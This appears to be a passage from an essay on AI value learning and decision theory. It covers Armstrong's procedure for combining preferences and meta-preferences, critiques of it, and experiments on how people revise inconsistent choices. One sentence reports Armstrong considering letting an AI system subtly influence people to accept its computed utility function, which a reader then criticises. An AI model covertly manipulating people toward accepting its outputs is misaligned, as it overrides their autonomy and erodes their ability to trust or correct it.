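Stuart Armstrong proposed a procedure that uses both ordinary preferences and meta-preferences. He set out an early formal version in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) and revised it the following year. He thinks earlier attempts were too elegant. For example, a theory that values only pleasure is complete but ignores most of what people care about. Armstrong aims instead for an "adequate" result. It should not be disastrous by the person's current values, and any strong value should strongly influence it unless the person's other values strongly oppose that value.

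The procedure starts with partial preferences, the comparisons that people make in their own mental models. It first groups similar ones and extends them to new situations. For example, a fear of being mugged in an alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft. Without this step, a utility function could match everything the person had said and still give no guidance about anything else.

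The next step is to put the preferences on a common scale, multiply each by its weight, and add them up. In the 2018 version, each value v has a weight w(v) from 0 to 100. It also has an endorsement θ(v, R) from −1 to 1, which measures how far v approves or disapproves of pursuing a goal R. Armstrong's rule amounts to

overall utility = Σ over goals R of max(0, Σ over values v of w(v) · θ(v, R)) · R.

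Armstrong's example is someone who likes bacon but wants to stay slim. Suppose these values have weights of 40 and 60, and each fully endorses its own goal. Always eating bacon satisfies the first goal completely and the second not at all, so it scores 40. Never eating it scores 60. If eating bacon only on Sundays achieves 0.7 of the first goal and 0.8 of the second, it scores 28 + 48 = 76, the highest of the three. Armstrong expects such compromises to score highest often because preferences are rarely complete opposites.

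The max in the formula prevents a lack of concern for something from counting as a preference for its opposite. Suppose the person also holds "I'm not worried about my weight", which has an endorsement of −1 for slimness. If this value has a weight of 20, the weight on slimness falls from 60 to 40. If it has a weight of 80, the total would be −20, but the formula replaces that with 0, so the person is treated as not caring about being slim rather than as wanting to be fat.

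Armstrong later found that simple addition doesn't work well when partial preferences overlap. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, each with strength 1. If each preference adds half a point to the better option and subtracts half a point from the worse one, A ends up 1 point above C. If they also report preferring A to C with strength 1, the gap doubles to 2, although their first two preferences already implied that A was better than C.

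In *Toy model piece #5* (2019), Armstrong replaced addition with a form of least squares. When each partial preference compares just two options, the method chooses scores s that minimise

Σ wᵢ · (s(xᵢ) − s(yᵢ) − wᵢ)²,

where wᵢ is the strength of the preference for xᵢ over yᵢ. In the example, A is 2 points above C before the person compares them directly, and 4/3 points above afterwards. The gap shrinks because a strength of 1 is less than the other two preferences implied.

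This is HodgeRank, except that errors on strong preferences count for more. Armstrong weights errors this way because people who call a preference weak usually mean both that one option is only slightly better and that they don't much mind getting the other. For Ana's original strengths of 2, 2 and 1, his version scores P at 0.75, Q at 0 and R at −0.75. The ranking is the same as HodgeRank's, but the gaps between the scores are wider.

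Armstrong also doubts that every preference should go into a sum. With addition, a large gain in one respect can make up for a near-total loss in another. An outcome that scores 9 and 1 on two preferences beats one that scores 5 and 4, by 10 to 9. For preferences about what kind of person to be, he suggests something closer to taking the minimum, which would favour the second outcome by 4 to 1.

### Letting higher preferences adjust lower ones

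We apply meta-preferences once the lower preferences have weights. We first combine the meta-preferences with one another in the same way, then use the result to raise or lower those weights. For example, someone who believes that all human enhancements are fine has a reason to give less weight to their own reluctance to have liposuction.

A preference about preferences doesn't automatically override the preferences it is about. As Armstrong points out, a vague wish to live by some formal standard needn't overrule a strong love for a particular person. Frankfurt's work might suggest otherwise, since he says, in a passage quoted by Pomona College, that people exercise free will by making their will conform to their second-order volitions. It may make sense to judge whether an addict is free by this test. But her second-order volitions are only part of the evidence about what she cares about,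 and they may conflict with each other too.

Armstrong gave a further reason in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. Someone could make all their preferences and meta-preferences agree by becoming indifferent to everything, or by caring about only one simple thing. He thinks the risk of losing something valuable this way outweighs the benefit of a tidier result. If many people with very different preferences reached similar conclusions, he would suspect that the process had thrown away most of what made them different.

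### Ana's revised numbers

Suppose Ana thinks small differences in pay should count when they add up. She ignored a difference of 3,000 when she chose P over Q and another 3,000 when she chose Q over R, but together they make the 6,000 that led her to choose R over P. This meta-preference gives her a reason to weaken her first two preferences but not the third. If it has a weight of 1.5 and counts fully against the first two, their strengths fall from 2 to 0.5.

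HodgeRank now gives a different result:

1. Her strengths around the cycle add up to 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.
2. Dividing this equally leaves 2/3 unexplained in each judgement.
3. The score differences are 0.5 − 2/3 = −1/6 for P over Q, −1/6 for Q over R, and 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 for R over P.
4. The scores are therefore −1/6 for P, 0 for Q and 1/6 for R.

The ranking is R, Q, P, which is the ranking by pay. Armstrong's weighted version gives the same order, with scores of −0.3, 0 and 0.3. Penalising each reversal by its strength gives a different answer:

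| Ranking | Judgements reversed | Original cost | Revised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | R over P | 1 | 1 |
| Q, R, P | P over Q | 2 | 0.5 |
| R, P, Q | Q over R | 2 | 0.5 |
| P, R, Q | Q over R, R over P | 3 | 1.5 |
| Q, P, R | P over Q, R over P | 3 | 1.5 |
| R, Q, P | P over Q, Q over R | 4 | 1 |

The rankings with the lowest penalty are now Q, R, P and R, P, Q, each of which reverses one of the weakened judgements. R, Q, P has twice the penalty because it reverses both.

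The better result for Ana depends on how she compares the two steps in how interesting the work is. If the step from P to Q matters as much to her as the step from Q to R, and an extra 6,000 outweighs both steps together, then an extra 3,000 should outweigh each one, which gives R, Q, P. But if one step matters much more than the other, 3,000 might outweigh only the smaller step, which would give one of the two tied rankings. Her meta-preference doesn't specify how the steps compare, so we would have to ask her.

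The result also depends on how strongly she holds the meta-preference. With a weight of 0.5, it would reduce her first two strengths only to 1.5, and HodgeRank would still return P, Q, R. With a weight of 1, all three strengths would be equal and the jobs would tie. A casual remark about small pay differences shouldn't carry enough weight to reverse her ranking, but a principle she has used for years might.

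Her judgements are still mostly cyclic with the revised strengths. The squared strengths add up to 1.5 and the squared leftovers to 4/3, so 89 per cent is cyclic, down from 93 per cent. The meta-preference has changed which ranking fits best, but the fit is only slightly better. If the meta-preference were strong enough to eliminate the first two judgements, only R over P would remain. There would be no cycle, but nothing would link Q to the other jobs. Armstrong's method would then put Q halfway between R and P, because there is no information about where it belongs.

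A different meta-preference would give Ana a different ranking. If she wished that money influenced her less, she would weaken her preference for R over P, and both methods would give P, Q, R.

### Preferences about the procedure itself

The last step lets a person's preferences about method change how the procedure works. A philosopher might want higher-level preferences to count for more, or simple principles to get extra weight. In the 2018 version, someone can endorse several methods to different degrees. Each method produces its own utility function, and the procedure adds these together, weighting each in proportion to how strongly the person endorses its method.

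In the revised version, we start with the highest-level preferences about method and combine them using the standard procedure. The result determines how we combine the preferences one level below, and we repeat this down to the lowest level. A preference about method can affect the process but can't directly set the outcome. For instance, we allow "simple preferences should get extra weight" but not "my final utility function should be simple".

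Armstrong uses the standard procedure at the top even for people who reject it, because the process has to start somewhere and produce an answer. Otherwise some preferences could reinforce or undermine themselves. "I want a simple moral system" is a simple preference, so giving extra weight to simplicity would make it stronger, which would give simplicity still more weight. "I want my values to be complex" is simple too, so acting on it could weaken it.

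The 2018 version deals with some loops by averaging. Values can endorse or oppose one another, but no value can endorse itself. The procedure lists the values in some order, starts with the first value's own weight, and then adjusts the weight of each later value by the endorsements of those before it, never going below zero. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the results.

For example, suppose someone holds "trust general principles over gut feelings" with weight 10 and "trust gut feelings over general principles" with weight 6, and each fully opposes the other. If we start with principles, they keep their weight of 10, and gut feelings fall to 0. If we start with gut feelings, they keep their weight of 6, and principles fall to 4. The averages are 7 for principles and 3 for gut feelings, so the stronger view counts for more, but the weaker one keeps some weight.

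A reader proposed another approach, in which each level of endorsement adjusts only the level directly below it and we keep adding levels. In this example, the weights would settle at 10 and 0, so the weaker view would disappear. If both started at 10, they would switch between 10 and 0 forever. The reader saw this as a way to detect a contradiction, whereas Armstrong's averaging would give each a weight of 5. Averaging always produces an answer, but the answer doesn't show how deep the disagreement was.

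The revised version avoids loops by requiring each meta-preference to refer only to those below it. This excludes preferences such as "penalise all simple meta-preferences", which would penalise itself.

The hardest case is that many people dislike being told what they want, and would reject any summary of their preferences because somebody else had produced it. In 2018 Armstrong suggested ignoring the objection if a person would object equally to every answer. If they would object more to some answers, he suggested counting that against those answers. Later he suggested involving people in building the utility function so that they would be more willing to accept it. He also considered letting an AI system subtly influence people to accept the result, provided we were confident that it was safe. A reader objected that anyone who discovered this would trust the system less, and asked why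 people shouldn't be free to change the result.

### Consistency as a meta-preference

The desire for consistent preferences is a meta-preference, and some people hold it only weakly. Someone may prefer living with a few contradictions to giving up something they love.

People may also endorse changes that look inconsistent to others. Armstrong says that his favourite film depends on his mood. He would like more control over his moods and would happily lose some of the worst ones, but he doesn't want to get rid of mood changes. An observer who averaged his choices to find his "real" favourite would remove variation he wants to keep. We can instead describe him as preferring one film in one mood and a different film in another, which is consistent.

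There are usually several ways to do this. Armstrong considers someone who wants a certain amount of company each week, and so seeks people out on some days and avoids them on others:

- **As an error:** The person must either want company or not, so we should discard one of the two desires.
- **As a preference about the total:** They want the week's amount to fall within a certain range, and each day's choice depends on how much company they have already had.
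- **As a means to something else:** They want to feel connected to people, and company is one way to achieve that. Television or virtual friends might do just as well.

Each description can go wrong if we apply it to everything. If we treat every conflict as an error, we may have no preferences left. If we treat every fluctuation as a preference, we would preserve every bad mood and passing whim. If we treat everything as a means, we might reduce a whole life to a few pleasant feelings. Armstrong concludes that consistency can't tell us which description to use, because we can decide what counts as inconsistent only after we decide what the person really prefers, and for that we need their meta-preferences.

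It may therefore seem odd that his procedure always produces a utility function, even for someone who doesn't care about consistency. His reasons are practical. Utility functions are easier to apply in new situations, and he expects people who gain more control over their own minds to become more consistent anyway, because inconsistent preferences lead to pointless losses. He would rather start with a reasonable utility function than let people drift towards an unpredictable one. He also allows utility to depend on a person's history and inner state, so the function can account for changing moods. But this doesn't help someone who knows that their preferences conflict, even after everything relevant is included, and wants to leave the conflict unresolved.

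### Whether people have enough higher preferences

The procedure relies on people having meta-preferences, and they may not have many. In an online discussion of moral inconsistency, one participant suggested resolving each conflict by appealing to a higher-level preference. Another replied that most people have at most two levels. A third said that when people notice a tension between two of their values, such as a belief in free markets and a concern about climate change, they often resolve it based on their emotions and social circle.

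Armstrong largely accepts this. In the 2018 post, he doubts that many people have strong views about how to combine their preferences, and suspects that those who do mostly want to protect a particular lower-level value. His basic procedure is meant for people without strong views on the subject. But for these people, the result depends more on the designer's choices. Adding preferences and taking something like their minimum can favour different outcomes, and a person with no view about method gives us no reason to choose one over the other. Armstrong hopes that all reasonable choices will lead to acceptable results, though he hasn't shown that they do.

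Meta-preferences can also be unstable. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. They will oppose it if they first hear that "lazy people can cheat" by having it, but not if they first hear that "efficient people can optimise". In 2018 he proposed averaging the opinions the person might form in futures where nobody manipulates them. An opinion's weight falls by a factor of 0.999 for each day it lies in the future, so one two years away counts for about half as much as one today. He acknowledged that he hadn't defined which futures were free of manipulation, though the method depends on it.

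The revised version relies on how people would answer short questions now. It also restricts meta-preferences such as "if I hear a convincing argument that something is good, I want to prefer it". Without a limit on the argument's length, a clever enough speaker could use such a meta-preference to give the person almost any preference.

### Steiner's criticisms

Charlie Steiner, another AI safety researcher, is sympathetic to Armstrong's aims but thinks the procedure has too many parts designed by hand. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* (2019), he compares it with early work on image recognition, in which researchers spent years designing features that people could understand, but much larger models with far fewer such features worked better. He also compares it with designing a dam before learning how water and concrete behave. He thinks we don't yet know enough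 about how people model one another's values to decide what the parts should be.

Armstrong had already defended designing some parts by hand. He compared it to giving an AI system a racing car with four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and letting the system finish the design. The AI may change almost everything, but a sensible starting point makes a good result more likely. He also leaves much of the grouping and extending of preferences to machine learning. One of Steiner's readers suggested that replacing more of the procedure with a large model might make people even less willing to accept its conclusions, if nobody could understand how the model had reached them.

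Steiner's other criticism is more serious for anyone who relies on meta-preferences, with or without AI. He argues that people are unreliable when they talk about how to reason, and that following their advice would often be disastrous. He trusts a procedure less with each step that relies on such advice. Someone might sincerely say that reason should always overrule emotion without realising that this would discount their love for their children.

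Armstrong's procedure offers some protection, because it includes the person's other preferences. A strong preference against killing everyone, for example, should count heavily against any combination that would recommend it. But preferences about method apply first and can reduce the weight of the preferences that should limit them. This is probably why Armstrong also wants separate checks on the final result. Designers could choose a few criteria for an acceptable outcome and test the utility function against them before anyone acts on it. Those criteria would reflect the designers' own values, so he warns them to notice when they are overruling the person.

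### Fixing values before settling the philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, worries that the procedure would lock in people's values too early. Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts, and about how to do philosophy well enough to find out. If there are moral facts and a powerful AI system has already adopted a utility function based on people's current preferences, the true moral theory might influence only a small part of the future, which Dai would consider a terrible outcome. He would prefer to delay the decision until most careful people accept a method of doing philosophy, as they now accept the methods of mathematics and science.

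Armstrong replies that he would follow a moral theory if given compelling reasons, but he thinks this unlikely. He adds that the procedure can include Dai's view as a meta-preference, such as "if philosophers agree after centuries of careful argument that there are moral facts, I want to follow them". Armstrong would give this a large weight but wouldn't let it override everything else, because however strongly Dai feels about it, he also cares about other things at other moments, and an accurate summary of his preferences would reflect that. To guarantee that the moral facts always overrode his other preferences, designers would have to build that rule into the procedure.

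This reply makes sense if the aim is to describe what Dai wants now, but his worry is that what he wants now may be wrong. He would be less concerned if the procedure were applied to a careful moral philosopher such as William MacAskill, but he thinks many other people have terrible meta-preferences. Armstrong says he would give more weight to the lower-level preferences in those cases. That may prevent some harm, but somebody would then have to decide whose meta-preferences are bad.

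Dai adds that MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, so a system that followed his meta-preferences would have to be able to do philosophy. Armstrong suggests that the system could simulate MacAskill until he found an approach he was happy with. But Armstrong expects his own procedure to produce something less satisfying, which MacAskill could understand but would find rather improvised.

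Armstrong's 2018 post gives a simple example of what can go wrong when we fix values early. Suppose a person will eventually give some value a weight of either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The procedure uses the average, 5, so either way the person will end up disagreeing with the system that is supposed to represent them. If they also want the system to agree with them, it will have a reason to push them towards 5. Armstrong can allow for some kinds of growth, such as learning facts that change which policies a person supports. He finds it much harder to allow for changes in what people fundamentally care about, and regards this as an unsolved problem.

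## What people do when shown their inconsistencies

Armstrong's procedure resolves people's contradictions for them. It is more direct to show people the contradiction and see what they do. They might change a judgement, change a principle that conflicts with it, or accept the conflict. Economists and psychologists have tested this since the 1960s, mostly with choices between gambles.

### Savage's reversal

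The American statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice relied on the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same result in some event, that event shouldn't affect which one a person prefers. For the Allais choices, the principle has the same implications as independence. But when Allais put a version of those choices to him at a conference in Paris in 1952, Savage gave the usual answers, F₁ over G₁ and G₂ over F₂.

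In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage explained why he then changed his mind. He pictured the draw from a hundred tickets and ignored tickets 12 to 100, where his choice made no difference. With the other eleven tickets, he faced the same choice in both cases, between a guaranteed prize and ten chances in eleven of winning five times as much. He preferred the guaranteed prize, so he kept F₁ and switched from G₂ to F₂.

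Savage believed he had "corrected an error". He accepted that preferences are subjective and in one sense can't be wrong, but thought that in a subtler sense they can. His example was a man buying a car who is tempted to add a radio because its price seems trifling next to the car's. The man then realises that he would never pay that much for a radio if he already owned the car.

Savage changed one of his two answers, the smallest change that could make them consistent. Switching from F₁ to G₁ instead would have been an equally small change, and the sure-thing principle doesn't favour either. He chose between them by asking himself a new question about the eleven tickets alone.

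Savage's reversal is good evidence of what he preferred, but not of what others should prefer. Allais saw no error in the usual answers. As Mongin emphasises, Allais presented the choices as an argument about how a rational person may choose, not just as a description of how real people do.

### Arguments on both sides

MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, tested whether other people would react as Savage did. He gave them decisions likely to produce violations of the postulates, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. However, it is hard to tell after such a conversation whether someone has changed their mind or is being polite to the experimenter.

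In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky dealt with this problem by supplying arguments on both sides. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais choices. Those who violated the sure-thing principle then read an argument for following it, and those who followed it read an argument for Allais's position. When they all chose again, few had changed their minds, and violating the principle was still the most common response.

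The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point to later work that confirmed the result by modern standards. One experiment recruited 147 people through the University of Osnabrück in Germany and paid them according to their choices:

| First answers | Argument they read | Followed the principle afterwards | Violated it afterwards |
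|---|---|---|---|
| 87 followed the principle | Allais's | 54 | 33 |
| 60 violated it | Savage's | 32 | 28 |

Sixty-five people switched sides, but the number who followed the principle only fell from 87 to 86. They were willing to revise their choices, but doing so didn't make the group more consistent.

The arguments did change which violations people made. At first, the violations were split fairly evenly between the usual Allais answers and the opposite pair, G₁ with F₂. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were the usual answers. Savage's argument persuaded most of those who had given the opposite pair, but fewer than half of those who had given the usual answers. Nobody seems to have offered a good reason for the opposite pair, and people seem more willing to treat a violation as a mistake when they can't think of a reason for it.

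Everyone in this experiment read an argument against their first answers, so the results don't show how many would have changed their answers if simply asked again.

### Endorsing a rule and then breaking it

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people decide which rules their choices should follow. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw diagrams of six rules in which coloured circles represented unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they could either have the rule applied or make the choice themselves. Under transitivity, for example, anyone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A rather than C. Any one decision could determine their pay, so they had a reason to endorse only the rules they wanted to follow.

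The participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations. If their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, they saw the rule and the choices side by side, with an explanation of the conflict. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

About 85 per cent of participants endorsed each rule, but they were no more likely to follow it than those who hadn't. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 468 conflicts between people's choices and the rules they had endorsed, people resolved 47 per cent by changing their choices to fit the rule and 13 per cent by dropping the rule. They left 37 per cent unresolved.

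Nielsen and Rehbeck define a mistake as a violation that a person would correct after understanding the rule and what it implies for their choices. By this definition, nearly half of the violations were mistakes.

Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule to check whether people would endorse any rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. Only 11 per cent of participants endorsed these opposites. When their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had endorsed, they dropped the rule 35 per cent of the time and changed their choices to fit it 20 per cent of the time.

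The results varied widely from rule to rule. The last column gives the percentage of conflicts with the opposite rule that people resolved by changing their choices to fit it:

| Rule | What it requires | Left unresolved | Dropped the rule | Changed choices to fit | Changed choices to fit the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Someone who picks A from A, B and C also picks A from A and B | 19% | 2% | 78% | 14% |
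| Transitivity | Preferences carry over along a chain | 17% | 5% | 66% | 0% |
| Consistency | Someone who picks A over B always does so | 13% | 0% | 79% | 43% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that two lotteries share doesn't change the choice | 41% | 0% | 55% | 25% |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one doesn't change the choice | 47% | 16% | 34% | 24% |
| Dominance | A lottery with a better chance of beating every amount is chosen | 49% | 21% | 29% | 44% |

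Ninety per cent of people endorsed dominance, more than any other rule, yet people left nearly half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve combining probabilities, so some people may not have understood the explanation of what they had done wrong.

Others may have got tired. People left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, though this difference could be due to chance. In another version, where people had to pay a dollar to choose for themselves instead of using a rule, the share left unresolved rose from 33 to 65 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck also mention a more principled reason for leaving a conflict alone, which is that someone can want to follow a rule in general but make an exception in a particular case.

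### Pressure to please the experimenter

The opposite rules show that few people endorsed rules indiscriminately, but participants may still have felt pressure to look sensible. They could easily guess that an economist would approve of transitivity and not its opposite.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's follow-up is more concerning, because people were just as willing to change their choices to fit a rule designed to be unappealing as to fit independence. They recruited 500 people online and tested only independence and its opposite, the unappealing rule. Three quarters endorsed independence and one quarter endorsed its opposite. When their choices conflicted with independence, people changed the choices to fit the rule 31 per cent of the time and dropped the rule 24 per cent of the time. For its opposite, the figures were 31 and 22 per cent.

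The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. Among those with below-average scores, 36 per cent changed their choices to fit independence and 17 per cent dropped the rule. Those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either, at 27 and 30 per cent. If people changed their choices because they had grasped the case for independence, we might expect high scorers to do so more often. People who changed their choices also responded faster, in 28 seconds on average compared with 41 for those who dropped the rule. They may have felt strongly about following the rule, or used it to settle a difficult choice. One participant wrote that the choices that broke the rule had been the most troubling to make.

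Some evidence suggests that people don't feel a strong pressure to comply with the experimenter. Slovic and Tversky's participants mostly ignored the arguments they read. In the Osnabrück experiment, Savage's argument persuaded 53 per cent of its readers and Allais's persuaded 36 per cent. If people had only wanted to please the experimenter, both arguments should have been equally persuasive. In a related experiment, people switched about as often after reading both arguments as after reading only the one against their choice.

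### Are the violations mistakes?

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. They asked whether people were more likely to change their choices to fit a rule than to fit its opposite. They found this only for the rules of irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They then ran a preregistered online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, which confirmed the original results but with smaller effects.

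Their conclusion seems right for dominance and independence. But there were only seven conflicts with the opposite of consistency and eight with the opposite of branch independence, so even a large difference would have been hard to detect. People brought their choices into line with consistency 79 per cent of the time, which doesn't suggest that they rejected it.

Bayle and colleagues think people may fail to recognise violations of more complicated rules even after an explanation. Alternatively, people may understand independence but disagree with it, as Allais did. Recording what people choose can't distinguish these possibilities, but asking them why might help. A few researchers inspired by Allais did this in the 1970s, and Mongin (2017) recommends their methods to decision theorists.

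Herweg and colleagues changed Nielsen and Rehbeck's design in ways that gave people more opportunity to reject a rule. They removed the opposite rules, which might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also described the rules neutrally as "choice assistants", and presented the lotteries so that participants could see what each would pay in the same circumstances. One of their choices was between these two lotteries, with prizes in euros:

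| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| L₂ | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries have a 20 per cent chance of paying 30. L₁ has a 62 per cent chance of paying at least 9, compared with 58 per cent for L₂, so dominance requires choosing L₁. But in the last column, someone who picked L₁ gets nothing and knows that L₂ would have paid 30. A person who wanted to avoid that regret might choose L₂ and stand by it. In an earlier experiment where the payoffs were a third of these amounts, in pounds, 42 per cent of 90 people chose L₂.

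Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept violating the rule and ended up not endorsing it. About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. Of the participants they could classify, about half the total, 24 per cent never violated a rule, 24 per cent did so only by mistake, and 52 per cent intentionally violated at least one.

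These results look very different from Nielsen and Rehbeck's, partly because the two experiments included different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed conflicts only to people who had endorsed the rule. Herweg and colleagues included everyone, but they chose lotteries that gave people a reason to violate the rules. Their definition of an intentional violation also covers violations by people who never understood the rule. Neither figure is a general estimate of how often violations are mistakes.

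### Revising without hearing about a rule

Researchers can also point out a contradiction without mentioning a general principle. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investment choices. They presented equivalent decisions in different ways, showed the students where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all the conditions the researchers tested. The exception involved a reference point, an imagined alternative against which the students could measure gains and losses.

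Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman gave people even less guidance. Participants divided a budget between risky payoffs, then saw their decisions again and could revise them, but nobody told them that anything was wrong. According to Herweg and colleagues, studies that give people another look at their choices generally find that those choices become more consistent with expected utility.

This suggests that a second look explains part of the improvement in the other experiments too. Giving people only a second look also avoids the pressure of recommending a rule. But Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that if people don't know which principle is at stake, we can't assume that they would prefer their second choice to their first.

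### Revising towards consistency

People can become more consistent without trying to. Suppose Ana sees that her preferences among the three jobs form a cycle and, flustered, changes one or more of her three answers at random. Six of the seven ways to do this produce a consistent ranking, and the other, reversing all three answers, produces another cycle.

Nielsen and Rehbeck's results for transitivity are close to what such random changes would produce. On about 32 occasions, people changed their lottery choices after seeing a violation of transitivity. On 27 of these, or 84 per cent, they kept the rule and their new choices fitted it. Random changes to a cycle of three would succeed 86 per cent of the time. The comparison is rough because some of the tests took a different form, and on some of the other five occasions people may have dropped the rule as well. Still, the success rate alone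 doesn't show that people were aiming for transitivity. Nobody changed their choices to fit its opposite, which is better evidence that they were.

To measure the effect of careless revision, an experimenter can also let people revise choices that were already consistent. Nielsen and Rehbeck didn't do this because they expected it to tire people, so careless changes could remove contradictions from their data but could add few. Herweg and colleagues did let participants revise all their choices related to each rule. In the Osnabrück experiment, where consistent people also had to choose again, new violations cancelled out the corrections.

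These experiments also show little about whether people look for the smallest revision. Anyone who resolves the Allais contradiction by changing their choices, as Savage did, makes the smallest possible change whether or not they mean to, because reversing both answers leaves the contradiction in place. A cycle of three is a better test, because people can remove it by reversing either one choice or two. But Nielsen and Rehbeck's main results record only whether the new choices fit the rule, not how many choices people changed.

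### Whether revisions last

A correction should outlast the experiment if it reflects what someone really prefers, but few studies of gambles have checked whether corrections last. Nielsen and Rehbeck's sessions lasted about an hour, and participants had only one chance to resolve each conflict. If they changed a choice to follow one rule and the change broke another rule they had endorsed, they weren't shown the new conflict. Benjamin and colleagues had people reconsider over several rounds, which can show whether their answers stop changing, but not whether the same people would invest differently a year later.

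### Giving up a moral principle

People may respond differently when the inconsistency involves a moral principle. Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, studied people who strongly endorsed a utilitarian principle of doing whatever produces the most good overall. In two experiments, participants considered a dilemma in which an overwhelming majority thought it would be wrong to follow the principle. This one case led them to revise their belief in the principle, and the change persisted over time.

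Someone who wanted to change as few verdicts as possible would usually have kept the principle and reversed the verdict on the dilemma. Horne and colleagues' participants seem to have held the verdict more firmly than the principle, or in belief revision terms, the verdict was more entrenched. They may also have changed their views less than it appears, because someone can lose confidence in a principle without abandoning it, or keep it and allow an exception.

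By contrast, Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants were more likely to change their choices than to drop a rule. One explanation is that people give up whichever of the two they feel less sure about. Most people don't strongly prefer one small lottery to another, but many are certain that some ways of saving lives are wrong. Horne and colleagues used a dilemma on which nearly everyone agreed, so their results don't show what happens when a principle conflicts with a weaker verdict. People do sometimes adjust weaker moral verdicts. For example, Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants judged turning the trolley more harshly after condemning the push.

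## Whether there is a consistent preference to recover

When Savage changed his answer to the second Allais choice, he described this as correcting an error. That suggests he had preferred F₂ all along and had misreported his preference the first time. Many attempts to resolve contradictory judgements rest on the same idea, which amounts to an argument:

1. A person's judgements are evidence of underlying preferences.
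2. Those preferences are consistent.
3. Contradictions between the judgements come from faults in how the person expresses the preferences, such as inattention, false beliefs or weak self-control.
4. So if we remove the effects of those faults, we recover the preferences.

If this is right, Ana already has one ranking of the three jobs, even if nobody can tell which, and reconstruction is a kind of discovery. The alternative is that she has no ranking until she or somebody else creates one through reconstruction. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't reveal what a person wants, but that leaves open whether a consistent preference exists.

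Some cases fit the discovery argument well. A person asked whether it is ever acceptable to kill might say "never", then make an exception for self-defence when someone mentions it. It seems natural to say that her preferences haven't changed and that her first answer was just a habit. In an online discussion, one participant used this example to argue that reflection corrects what people state without changing their real, consistent preferences. Another replied that he had reflected and found that his preferences violated the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. We could tell him to reflect for longer, but he asked how much reflection would be enough. Without an answer, no evidence could count against the claim that everyone's real preferences are consistent.

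### The inner rational agent

Economists usually measure how well off people are by how far their preferences are satisfied, which works only if those preferences are stable and consistent. When experiments showed that they often aren't, many economists responded with what the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without error, and use that to measure welfare. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made if they had full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

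*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. The agent has consistent preferences, but the shell gives it poor information and carries out its decisions badly. No economist believes this literally, but purification can work only if people have some capacity to form consistent preferences through error-free reasoning. Infante and colleagues find no psychological theory that supports this assumption.

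Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, reflective thinking, but the reflective kind may not be the rational agent we are looking for. Automatic thinking evolved first and must once have guided action by itself. Reflection may have developed to help with difficult cases. If so, we have no reason to expect it to produce a complete set of preferences alone.

The theory of error also adds little to the explanation of what people do. Suppose customers in a cafeteria tend to choose whatever is at the front of the counter. We can explain this by saying they notice those items first and give more weight to their attractions. Calling one arrangement of the counter undistorted and the others distorted doesn't help us predict what customers will choose.

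Purification is more plausible when everyone can agree on what counts as a better option. Some energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It seems safe to assume that they would rather pay less, so we can call their choices mistakes. This works because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever any customer thinks, but there is no similar independent ranking for cake and fruit, or for interesting work and pay.

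### Which answer is undistorted?

In a 1990 experiment, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The experimenters gave other students a mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Every student would leave with either a mug or some money, so the two groups faced the same decision. Yet the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers.

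Random mistakes can't easily explain this, because mistakes equally likely in either direction wouldn't make one group's median more than twice the other's. A better explanation is that people give losses more weight than equal gains, and only the sellers were thinking about losing a mug. But this doesn't show which figure is wrong. The sellers may have exaggerated how much they would miss the mug, or the choosers may have underestimated how much they would enjoy owning it. Both groups knew what a mug was, and nobody had given them false information.

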